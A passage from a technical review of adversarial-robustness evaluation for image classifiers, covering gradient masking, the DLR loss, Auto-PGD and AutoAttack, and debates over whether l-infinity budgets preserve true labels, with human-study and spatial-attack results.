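A step that rounds pixel values can mask the gradient. Rounding has a slope of 0 almost everywhere, so backpropagation returns zeros. The attacker can keep the rounding when running the network forward and leave it out when computing the gradient. A defence that changes the image at random gives a different gradient on every run, but the attacker can average the gradients over many runs.

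Large logits can mask the gradient with no extra component at all. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss can also be written as

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y).$$

If the correct class leads every other class by at least $m$ logits, each wrong-class probability $p_i$ is at most $e^{-m}$. Now multiply all the logits by a constant $c$. No label changes anywhere, so exactly the same adversarial examples exist. But the lead grows to $cm$, and for a network with $K$ classes, no entry of the new gradient can be larger than

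$$c\,(K - 1)\,e^{-cm}\,G,$$

where $G$ is the largest entry, in absolute value, of any difference $\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y$ before the multiplication. As $c$ grows, the exponential shrinks far faster than the factor $c$ increases.

A sign step ignores the size of the gradient, so a shrinking gradient stops PGD only once 32-bit arithmetic rounds the wrong-class probabilities to 0. In the cat example, where the correct class led by one logit, multiplying the logits by 200 is enough, because the largest wrong-class probability becomes about $10^{-87}$ and is stored as 0.

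Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was exactly 0 in a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. An attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered the defence's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective, and an attack using a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits lowered accuracy to 41.16%.

### A scale-free loss and adaptive steps

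That loss is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the correct class's lead, so the loss is positive only when the network is wrong. For the cat photograph, with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0, the loss is −1/3. Multiplying the logits by 200 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays at −1/3. After the attack, with logits of 1.2, 1.5 and −1.0, the loss is 0.3/2.5, or 0.12.

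Carlini and Wagner's logit margin also avoids vanishing probabilities, but it scales with the logits, so very large or very small logits could still cause numerical problems. In Croce and Hein's tests, attacks using the margin gave robust accuracies up to 21 points higher than attacks using DLR on individual models, and never more than 5 points lower.

The targeted version of DLR replaces the numerator with $z_y - z_t$, where $t$ is the target class, and the denominator with $z_{(1)} - (z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})/2$. With the original denominator, the numerator and denominator would be equal whenever the target was the third-ranked class, so the loss would stay at −1 and have zero gradient.

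A poor step size can also make PGD fail, as Mosbach and colleagues had shown. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps at seven fixed sizes from ε/100 to 2ε, and the loss levelled off below the best known value every time. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, chooses the step size as it goes:

1. Start with steps of 2ε, which can cross the whole box at once.
2. Give each move a weight of 0.75 and add a quarter of the previous move, so that the search keeps some of its direction.
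3. In a run of 100 steps, check progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
4. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change there.
5. After halving, continue from the best point found so far.

In the two-pixel example, PGD with steps of 0.04 ended up alternating between two points. Only every other step raised the loss, so a search with this rule would halve its step size and get closer to the peak. The user sets only the total number of steps.

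Averaged over 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness, the new loss mattered more than the new step rule:

| Search method | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, fixed steps of ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Switching the loss from cross-entropy to DLR with fixed steps lowered average robust accuracy by 4.4 points, while keeping cross-entropy and switching to Auto-PGD lowered it by only 0.8 points.

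### AutoAttack and the 49 models

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other the targeted DLR loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. The targeted attacks try the nine most likely wrong classes. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model and counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail.

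Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent defence papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher than that of the original evaluation, which had used 200 steps from each of 180 starts.

The CIFAR-10 results below include defences by Zhang and Xu, by Pang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues, along with the single-step training from *Fast is better than free*. All the percentages are robust accuracies, at 8/255 or 0.031:

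| Defence | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| *Fast is better than free* | 46.06% | 45.90% | 43.22% | 53.32% | 43.21% |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
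| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The defence by Zhang and Xu had looked more than 20 points better than the network of Mądry and colleagues but was actually almost 8 points worse. Changing the attack's loss was enough to reveal this. The same change reduced the accuracy of the defence by Pang and colleagues from 89.48% to zero. For the defence by Xiao and colleagues, every gradient-based attack did worse than Square Attack, a typical sign of gradient masking.

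These results roughly fit the first-order conjecture on the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, where all the newer attacks together gained only 3 points over the published figure. On other defences, the conjecture fails badly if "PGD" means the usual version with cross-entropy and fixed steps, because Auto-PGD on the DLR loss is also a first-order attack and found far more errors.

The results differed on MNIST. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, Auto-PGD left 90.57% accuracy with either cross-entropy or targeted DLR, and 89.75% with untargeted DLR and five restarts. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 88.56%. It matched or beat the other three attacks on all nine MNIST models. One likely reason is that robust MNIST networks learn something close to rounding, which flattens the loss over much of the box. Square Attack also had 5,000 queries per image, so the attacks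 didn't use equal compute.

The conjecture doesn't cover Square Attack, so this result can't refute it. But Mądry and colleagues had expected their networks to resist attackers who lack gradients even better than those who have them, and in this case they were wrong.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

AutoAttack's fixed settings make results comparable, but they can't suit every defence. Evaluators build an adaptive attack for a particular defence, after working out what might make standard attacks fail. Croce and Hein themselves had to change AutoAttack for randomised defences. They averaged 20 gradients at each step and got lower accuracies than published in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven.

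An attack adapted to a defence can still make it look more robust than it is. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) studied defences that pick one of several networks at random for each input. The usual adaptive attack ran PGD on the average loss of all the networks, and under it one such defence appeared about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network.

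A small example shows the flaw. Suppose the defence picks one of two linear classifiers with equal probability. The first makes an error if the first input value rises by more than 0.9, and the second makes an error if the second value does. The attacker may move the input a straight-line distance of up to 1. Raising either value by 1 causes an error in one classifier, so the defence is wrong half the time. But the gradient of the average loss points diagonally, and moving that way raises each value by only 0.71, which causes no error in either classifier. With the logistic loss and weights of 1, the average loss is about 0.60 at the diagonal point and 0.54 at either point where the attack succeeds, so even a perfect search for the highest average loss would fail.

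Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that PGD on the average loss of a randomised defence's classifiers can miss adversarial examples. Their attack goes through the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the average accuracy. Under this attack, the randomised defence was less robust than the single network it had seemed to beat. They also note that in 2020 a team led by Florian Tramèr broke thirteen published defences, most of which had come with adaptive evaluations.

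Croce and colleagues therefore restrict which models can enter RobustBench and invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially when AutoAttack flags a result as suspicious.

### Results from 2026

An attack with too few steps can make a network look much more robust than it is. When Huang and colleagues lengthened their l-infinity attack at 0.375/255 from 10 steps to 100, ViT-B/16 lost another 27.7 points of accuracy on the images it had originally labelled correctly. The median drop across their 42 pretrained networks was 9.75 points, and DINO ViT-B/16 lost only 1.7. These drops are hard to reconcile with the quick levelling-off that Mądry and colleagues saw, at least for networks without adversarial training. Four adversarially trained networks, which Huang and colleagues tested under an l2 budget, lost no accuracy between 10 and 200 steps.

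Accuracy after 10 steps did not predict which networks would lose the most accuracy with more steps. In the l2 tests, its rank correlation with the later drop was −0.006. A better predictor was how much more ten steps of PGD reduced the correct class's lead than one step did, relative to the reduction predicted by the gradient at the original image. Its rank correlation with the later drop was 0.81. If the gradient keeps changing direction during the search, a few extra steps strengthen the attack a lot, and many more steps strengthen it further.

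*Geometry Is Not Robustness* recorded every step of PGD on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST. Two of the networks, trained at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, had similar loss curves when attacked at 0.1, ending at average losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Their robust accuracies at 0.1 were also close, at 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar curves are what one would expect. The paper concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, but it compares these curves with accuracies under attacks at 0.2, which were 8.35% and 68.24%.

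Its gradient measurements are more informative. At the first step, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 in the network trained at a budget of 0.1 and only 0.20 in the one trained at 0.2. The second network was still more robust at both budgets, so steady gradients aren't a measure of robustness, although they make the loss easier to maximize with PGD.

The top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255 has changed little. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* listed a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place, with 73.71% robust accuracy. In a July survey, Bunzel found no model on that leaderboard newer than 2024.

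## Whether every image in the ball deserves the same label

An evaluation counts a network as wrong on an image if the network gives any point in the surrounding l-infinity ball a label different from the original. This is fair only if the original label is still correct at that point. Researchers have offered several reasons to assume it is, and these reasons support very different budgets.

### Arguments for the ball

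The oldest argument, from Goodfellow and colleagues, is that a classifier shouldn't react to changes too small to store. They limit this to problems with well-separated classes, since otherwise even a tiny change could cross a real border between classes.

The argument is sound, but it applies to almost no actual attacks. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is eight recorded levels, and the MNIST budget of 0.3 is about 76. Camera noise can amount to several levels, but using it in place of file precision doesn't solve the problem, because noise hides a change to one pixel much better than a change to a whole region. If every value has independent noise with a standard deviation of eight levels, the average of 1,000 values has a standard deviation of about a quarter of a level, so raising all of them by eight levels is easy to detect.

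For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues give a separate reason in a footnote. Each pixel roughly encodes ink or no ink, so a classifier should cope with perturbations in a range of width 0.5, their budget of 0.25 in each direction. They add that people can easily read the altered digits. That was true of the images they made with FGSM, but an attacker could use the same budget to draw faint strokes of another digit.

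Mądry and colleagues choose the attack set to capture visual similarity between images. They call the l-infinity ball a natural choice and leave more comprehensive notions of similarity to future research. They didn't test this choice on people, and few others did at the time. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms. Half of the 27 used them because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

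A more modest argument treats the ball as an easy test. If a network mislabels a photograph after a change people barely notice, it has failed, whatever else the ball contains. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, criticise the ball but still call robustness within it a useful benchmark task. The argument only requires that the original label is still correct for the one adversarial image, which anyone can check by looking. Robust accuracy, certification and adversarial training require much more, because they treat the original label as correct at every point of the ball, including those nobody has looked at.

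The ball is also convenient, because clipping projects onto it exactly, different groups can use the same ε, and nobody has to inspect the images. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that a perfect replacement, a distance measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, would be as hard to find as a perfect classifier. With such a measure, anyone could store one example of each class, give every new image the label of the nearest example, and never make a mistake. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields such a measure, with a distance of 0 between images of the same class and 1 between all others. But a measure could be far from perfect and still match human judgement better than the l-infinity norm does.

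### Grey images

At a budget of 0.5, every attack set contains the same uniform grey image, and a network can give this image only one label. With ten equally common classes, that label would count as wrong for 90% of the test set, so no network could have a robust accuracy above 10%.

Low-contrast images lose their content at smaller budgets. If an image's highest and lowest values differ by at most 2ε, the attacker can make the whole image uniform. At ε = 0.3, this applies to any image whose values span 0.6 or less, while at ε = 8/255 the values can span at most 16 levels.

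Carlini and colleagues use the same idea to check attacks. With no limit on the change, an attack should eventually succeed on every image, if only by turning it into a real example of another class. If the attack fails on any image, the evaluator has applied it incorrectly.

MNIST digits span nearly the full pixel range from 0 to 1, so an attacker with a budget below 0.5 can't erase them but can dim the old strokes and add new ones. With a budget of 0.3, new strokes on the black background can reach 0.3 while the old ones fall to 0.7. With a budget of 0.4, the values are 0.4 and 0.6, so a new stroke can be two thirds as bright as a dimmed old one.

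### Invariance attacks

An invariance attack changes an image so that people would label it differently but the model's label stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues showed that such attacks can work on MNIST within the usual norm budgets. *Fundamental Tradeoffs*, by the same five researchers, extended the work.

The simplest target is a network that rounds every pixel value to 0 or 1 before classifying the image. The attacker starts with a picture of a one and raises some background pixels to just under 0.5 so that they form a four. People see a four, but rounding removes the new strokes, so the network classifies the same rounded image as before.

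The researchers' automated l-infinity attack doesn't use a network at all:

1. Choose a class that the digit could plausibly turn into, such as 4 or 7 for a 1.
2. Take the training images of that class and rotate them by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%.
3. Find the transformed image closest to the original digit.
4. Move the original's pixel values towards that image as far as the budget allows.

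One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. Everyone gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

| Budget ε | Success of the automated attack | Success by hand |
|---|---|---|
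| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Jacobsen and colleagues give both 14% and 21% for the automated attack at 0.3, the customary MNIST budget, so its exact success rate is uncertain. People editing images by hand could change the digit about a quarter of the time at that budget, and nearly always at 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues then measured how often networks agreed with the new labels people gave the successful examples. Binary-ABS, one of the defences in the table, rounds its input and compares it with a learned model of each digit.

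| Network | Agreement at 0.3 | Agreement at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33% | 51% |
| PGD training at 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 0% | 8% |

These percentages come from only a few dozen images. The comparison also depends on the choice of undefended network, since the one in the 2019 paper agreed with people on none of the successful l-infinity examples either. Better evidence comes from a series of networks with the same architecture and training budgets from 0 to 0.4, which agreed with people less often as the training budget increased.

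The effect also extended beyond the training budget. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on invariance attacks at 0.3 and above, because training had made it ignore changes that alter the correct label. It was still vulnerable to changes that preserve the label, with only 6% accuracy under an ordinary PGD attack at 0.3.

A proof of robustness does not protect a network against invariance attacks. Huan Zhang and colleagues had trained a network and proved that it labels at least 87% of the MNIST test set correctly and that no change of up to 0.4 to those images can alter the label. On the 100 automated examples at 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time, which is about the rate expected from guessing. The proof is correct, but it shows only that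 the network's label stays the same, and on these images the label should have changed.

### The trade-off between two kinds of error

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of budget can prevent both ordinary and invariance attacks. For an image $x$, let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes people see another class. Because norms don't match human perception, some images of the same class are more than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ away from $x$.

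- If the budget is smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a network can be robust throughout the ball and still mislabel those more distant images.
- If the budget is larger, a network that gives the same label throughout the ball must mislabel the nearby image of another class.

A budget that is too large is worse than one that is too small, because it rewards a network for making errors instead of just leaving some errors untested. Avoiding this requires keeping ε below $\varepsilon^*(x)$, which varies between images. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others, and they doubt that one radius can suit a whole dataset. To be safe for every image, a single budget has to be small enough for the image that is easiest to change.

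Ordinary test sets don't reveal the problem. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so the dataset contains nothing like a dim four drawn over a one. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a small model. In a simplified version, each input has two numbers, and its true label is the sign of the first, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. The second is always 1 or −1, and its sign matches the label in 99% of the dataset, though it would rarely be reliable elsewhere. A network that uses only the second number has 99% accuracy under any change smaller than 1. But a change slightly larger than 0.5 can flip the true label without changing the network's prediction.

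They suggest a real feature of this kind, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4 but isn't what makes a digit an 8. They rotated and shifted the training digits before attacking them, to make networks rely less on such features. The resulting networks' labels matched people's labels more often, but networks trained this way at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

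They limited the experiments to MNIST because nobody had trained a network on a harder dataset to be robust to such large changes. For photographs, they cite other researchers' examples. A patterned change of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. Changes of 32/255 can gradually turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) deals with large changes that leave a network's label unchanged, and describes as an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over to these large ones.

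### What people see at the same distance

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) tested whether images that are close in a norm look alike to people. Its l-infinity experiment used 100 CIFAR-10 images, a budget of 0.1 (about 25 levels) and 99 participants, who each labelled 25 images.

One group saw the original images. The other two saw images from PGD attacks on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. After each PGD step, the researchers adjusted the image to raise or lower its structural similarity (SSIM) to the original. SSIM is designed to track perceived image quality.

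| Images | Human accuracy, l-infinity distance of 0.1 | Human accuracy, l2 distance of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91% | 93% |
| Attacked, high structural similarity | 79% | 89% |
| Attacked, low structural similarity | 36% | 57% |

The two attacked groups differed greatly at the same distance, so the norm alone is a poor guide to what people will see. But the l-infinity distance is about three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and the l2 distance is twelve times the usual 0.5, so the study doesn't show that labels change at 8/255. Sharif and colleagues also stress that earlier papers' adversarial examples may well have been imperceptible, because an attack doesn't have to produce the most visible change its budget allows.

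*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* criticises this study for testing only three norms. The paper tested people on smaller changes and compared their responses with all pixel p-norms, structural similarity, distances inside a deep network and one further measure. It cautions against using any of these measures to define a small change. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) also reject norms as a stand-in for human judgement. They collected people's ratings of adversarial images in a public database and used the ratings to evaluate fifteen other measures.

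People can notice that an image has been altered and still give it the same label. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each person judged ten photographs in five versions: the original and attacks with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They did poorly at the smallest budgets, spotted most alterations at 4/255, and were right more than 80% of the time at 8/255. The participants had seen examples and knew what to look for, so casual viewers would probably notice less. Still, a change of 8/255 is clearly not invisible in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

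### CIFAR-10 images attacked at eight levels

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether perturbed images still deserve their original labels at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Their best network, which set a record for robust accuracy, mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 labelled these attacked images and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. The people then labelled the originals.

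Human accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. If people had labelled all the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would have been 90.46%, about 9.5 points short of 100%. But they also made mistakes on the originals, so the attack probably accounts for only about 6 of those points.

Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (about 7% of the test set) were invalid. They call 39% of these deceptive, because the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong label. Some deceptive images had features of birds, deer or dogs that weren't in the originals. The rest of the invalid images were ambiguous and didn't clearly show anything.

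Of the invalid images, about 280 (2.8% of the test set) were deceptive, and the evaluation penalises a network for labelling these as people do. The other invalid images were ambiguous and may have no better label than the original, so a network that keeps that label isn't clearly wrong.

The researchers propose removing all 727 from the benchmark, which raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. This probably overstates the network's robustness. AutoAttack searches for any image that causes an error, whether or not people would still recognise the object. An invalid result shows that the ball contains at least one image that doesn't deserve the original label, but the same ball may contain a recognisable image that the network misclassifies. The evaluator would have to search for such an image before discounting the error.

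There were only three raters, all from the research team. The team's fitted curves for robust accuracy level off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect synthetic data. They note that this is close to the human figure, but two rough estimates could easily agree by chance.

The share of invalid images also depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Guy Gaziv and colleagues, which found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. This is probably because robust networks rely more on the features that people use, which an attack then has to change. If so, attacks on more robust networks will produce more invalid images at the same budget. The problem may also affect adversarial training. In one example, a ten-step training attack turned a horse into something that people could take for a dog, and training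 would still have labeled it "horse".

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes two more deceptive images at 8/255. The attack made a network label a house as a road and the sea as a mountain, and most of a lecture audience chose the same wrong labels from a short list. Two hand-picked images don't show how common this is.

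The note is mainly about a published attack that had appeared to break the same defence. That attack ran up to 20 rounds of PGD, and each round measured the budget from the previous round's output, not from the original image. The total change could reach 160/255, large enough for noise to overwhelm the picture.

### Flat and textured regions

Changes within the same pixel limit can be obvious in one part of a photograph and almost invisible in another. People are sensitive to differences between neighbouring areas, and existing variation hides new variation, which vision scientists call masking. A pattern of plus and minus eight levels is easy to see in a clear sky where neighbouring values differ by one level, but easy to miss in grass, where they may differ by 40.

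*Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) measured higher human sensitivity to pixel changes in MNIST than in CIFAR-10. This fits the difference between the images, which are mostly flat black background in MNIST and include many textured photographs in CIFAR-10.

The arrangement of the changes matters as well. On a plain grey background, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could write a word by brightening the letters by eight levels and darkening everything around them by eight. The 16-level difference would make the word readable on an ordinary screen. If the attacker shuffled the same changes at random, the result would look like fine grain.

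An evaluator could allow larger changes in textured regions and smaller ones in flat regions. The attack set would still be a box, with a separate ε for each pixel value, so clipping would work as before. The changes would be more evenly visible across the image, but an attacker could still arrange them into a meaningful shape.

Redgrave and Czajka use an extreme version of this idea in adversarial training. They set the budget to zero for the pixels that matter most to the label, according to a person or a previously trained robust network. This makes the training attack less likely to destroy the features that identify the object. Their tests still let the attacker change every pixel.

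### What smaller budgets avoid and what they cost

The usual reply is that a smaller budget would prevent most label changes. The MNIST results support this, since reducing the budget from 0.4 to 0.3 cut the success of handmade invariance attacks from 88% to 26%. Sharif and colleagues accept that it might be impossible to fool people at lower limits than theirs, but point out that attacks might then also miss real adversarial examples.

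Redgrave and Czajka's results for CIFAR-10 give an idea of this cost. They trained the same wide architecture in three ways and tested each with AutoAttack at several budgets:

| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 93.55% | 37.51% | 5.62% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| PGD on all pixels | 83.85% | 80.07% | 75.96% | 66.31% | 45.52% |
| PGD, important pixels left alone | 86.07% | 81.26% | 75.73% | 63.04% | 36.50% |

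A budget of two levels is enough to show that the ordinary network is vulnerable, but it barely separates the two robust networks, which are 9 points apart at eight levels. Attacks also find far fewer errors at two levels, where the network trained with PGD on all pixels loses 7.9 points, compared with 38.3 at eight.

In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, 1,902 of the 2,629 images that fooled the network at 8/255 were still valid. A smaller budget would avoid many of the 727 invalid images, but most of the errors it would miss are probably real.

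Sharif and colleagues suggest setting a separate limit for each image, which would avoid this compromise. But someone would have to find how far each image can change before it no longer deserves its label, either by asking people about every image or by using an automated method that is as reliable as their judgment.

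## Changes and attackers that the ball leaves out

A network can resist every change in the l-infinity ball and still fail on changes that people would hardly notice. Suppose a 32 by 32 colour picture is black on the left and white on the right. Moving the edge one pixel to the left turns a whole column white. This changes 96 values (32 pixels in three colours) from 0 to 1, which is about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255. The l2 distance is √96, or about 9.8, while the usual l2 budget is 0.5. With linear interpolation, even a shift of 0.04 of a pixel falls outside the l-infinity ball. So does brightening a whole photograph by 10/255, which doesn't change what it shows.

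### Rotations and translations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested networks on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about 10% of their width, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacker searches over three numbers, the horizontal shift, the vertical shift and the angle, instead of thousands of pixel values.

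They compared one random transformation, the worst of ten random ones, 200 gradient steps on the three numbers, and a grid of 5 × 5 shifts and 31 angles (775 combinations). The table gives the accuracy each one left:

| Network | Unaltered | Random | Worst of ten | Gradient steps | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.31% | 94.23% | 73.32% | 79.84% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, l-infinity training | 98.65% | 88.02% | 51.18% | 81.23% | 1.20% |
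| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.62% | 60.93% | 20.13% | 62.69% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity training | 80.21% | 58.33% | 19.38% | 33.24% | 6.02% |

On MNIST, the l-infinity-trained network was much less accurate than the ordinary one, mainly because of shifts. With shifts alone, the ordinary network kept 89.80% accuracy and the l-infinity-trained one kept 34.13%. With rotations alone, they were about equal. On CIFAR-10, both networks failed on nearly every image.

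Networks can misclassify rotated or shifted images even when no part of the image is lost. Engstrom and colleagues added a black border to keep the edges from being cut off, and an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy still fell from 91.81% to 6.55%.

Gradient steps did worse than ten random guesses on all four networks. Plots of the loss against shift and angle had many low peaks, and on MNIST also large flat regions. A search in pixel space has thousands of directions in which to get past a low peak, but a search over shift and angle has only three. Having so few dimensions also makes a grid search feasible, which it would never be for pixel values. The grid result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the angles are 2 degrees apart and the shifts 1.5 pixels apart, so the grid can miss stronger attacks in between.

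Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised accuracy under the grid attack to 58.90% on CIFAR-10, and training on the worst of ten random transformations raised it to 69.17%. Adding a majority vote over several randomly transformed copies of each input raised it to 82%. On ImageNet, random transformations in training raised accuracy only from 31.42% to 32.90%, and the best combination reached 56%.

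### Large changes to a few pixels

Sharma and Chen attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with changes that ignore the limit of 0.3 per pixel. Their main attack, EAD (the elastic-net attack on deep networks), minimises

$$c \cdot f(z, t) + \beta \|z - x\|_1 + \|z - x\|_2^2,$$

where $x$ is the original image, $z$ the altered one, and $f$ falls as the target class $t$ pulls ahead of the others. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the error against the size of the change. The l1 term favours changing few pixels. With β = 0 only the l2 term remains, which gives Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack.

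The adversarial images were built on three undefended networks and then tested on the defended one. At a moderate confidence setting, the targeted EAD attack succeeded on 85.8% of images, with an average l1 change of about 50. An l-infinity budget of 0.3 allows a total change of about 235 across 784 pixels, so EAD used about a fifth of that total. But it concentrated the change, and the largest change to a pixel averaged 0.995, well above the 0.3 limit. PGD's highest success rate was 68.5%, at a budget of 0.6 and with an average l1 change of 188.

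Sharma and Chen conclude that l-infinity distance alone is a poor measure of visible distortion. They judged the distortion by looking at examples themselves and did not test it on other people. Their results do not contradict the network's claimed robustness, which covers only changes of up to 0.3.

Enlarging the ball to a budget of 0.4 and repeating the training didn't help. The resulting network had 11.35% accuracy on both unaltered and attacked digits. This is the share of ones in the MNIST test set, so the network had probably learned to call every digit a one. Other training methods have since worked at 0.4.

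### How the MNIST network resists changes of 0.3

Mądry and colleagues inspected their MNIST networks and found that training had switched off most of the first layer. Only 3 of its 32 filters still mattered, and each of these had a single non-zero weight, so it looked at one pixel at a time. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give approximate formulas for the three filters in one of the networks:

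$$\max(0,\; 0.6(x - 0.3)), \qquad \max(0,\; 1.34(x - 0.3)), \qquad \max(0,\; 0.86(x - 0.7))$$

Each filter outputs 0 until the pixel passes a threshold:

| Pixel value | First filter | Second filter | Third filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 (black, raised as far as the budget allows) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 (white, lowered as far as the budget allows) | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 1 (white) | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

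An l-infinity attacker can dim the strokes of a digit but can't make the black background register as ink. An l2 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn four black pixels fully white, and the filters then respond as they would to real ink. With an l1 budget of 10, the attacker can do this to ten pixels. The threshold protects the background only if it is at least as large as the biggest change allowed to a black pixel, and these l1 and l2 budgets allow any single pixel to go from black to white.

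Thresholds alone did not protect a network even against l-infinity attacks. When Mądry and colleagues built them into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

The filters also weaken gradient attacks that use other norms. Their slope is 0 until a black pixel rises above 0.3, so the gradient carries almost no information about which pixels to raise. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network of this kind and attacked it with an l2 budget of 2. Accuracy was 78.1% under PGD but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label. The strongest combination of l2 attacks reduced it to 11.3%, hardly better than the 8.5% of an undefended network.

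### The claim of l2 resistance

Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network against l2 attacks using PGD and reported that it resisted these too, with quite good accuracy even at a distance of 4.5. Their plot implied that it took an l2 change of more than 5 to make the network misclassify the median image. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested the released network with a wide range of attacks and found that a change of 1.4 was enough.

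An l2 change of 1.4 spread evenly over the image would move each pixel by 0.05, which is far inside the l-infinity ball. The successful changes must therefore mostly concentrate on a few pixels.

At an l2 distance of 1.5, the l-infinity-trained network kept 88% accuracy against a gradient attack, 37% against the Boundary Attack, and 35% against all the attacks together. An undefended network kept 8%, so l-infinity training gave some l2 resistance, though much less than the original figures suggested. Against an attacker who could change up to 12 pixels by any amount, the trained network had 0% accuracy and the undefended one had 19%. That attack adds black and white specks until the network makes an error, then restores as many pixels as it can while keeping the error.

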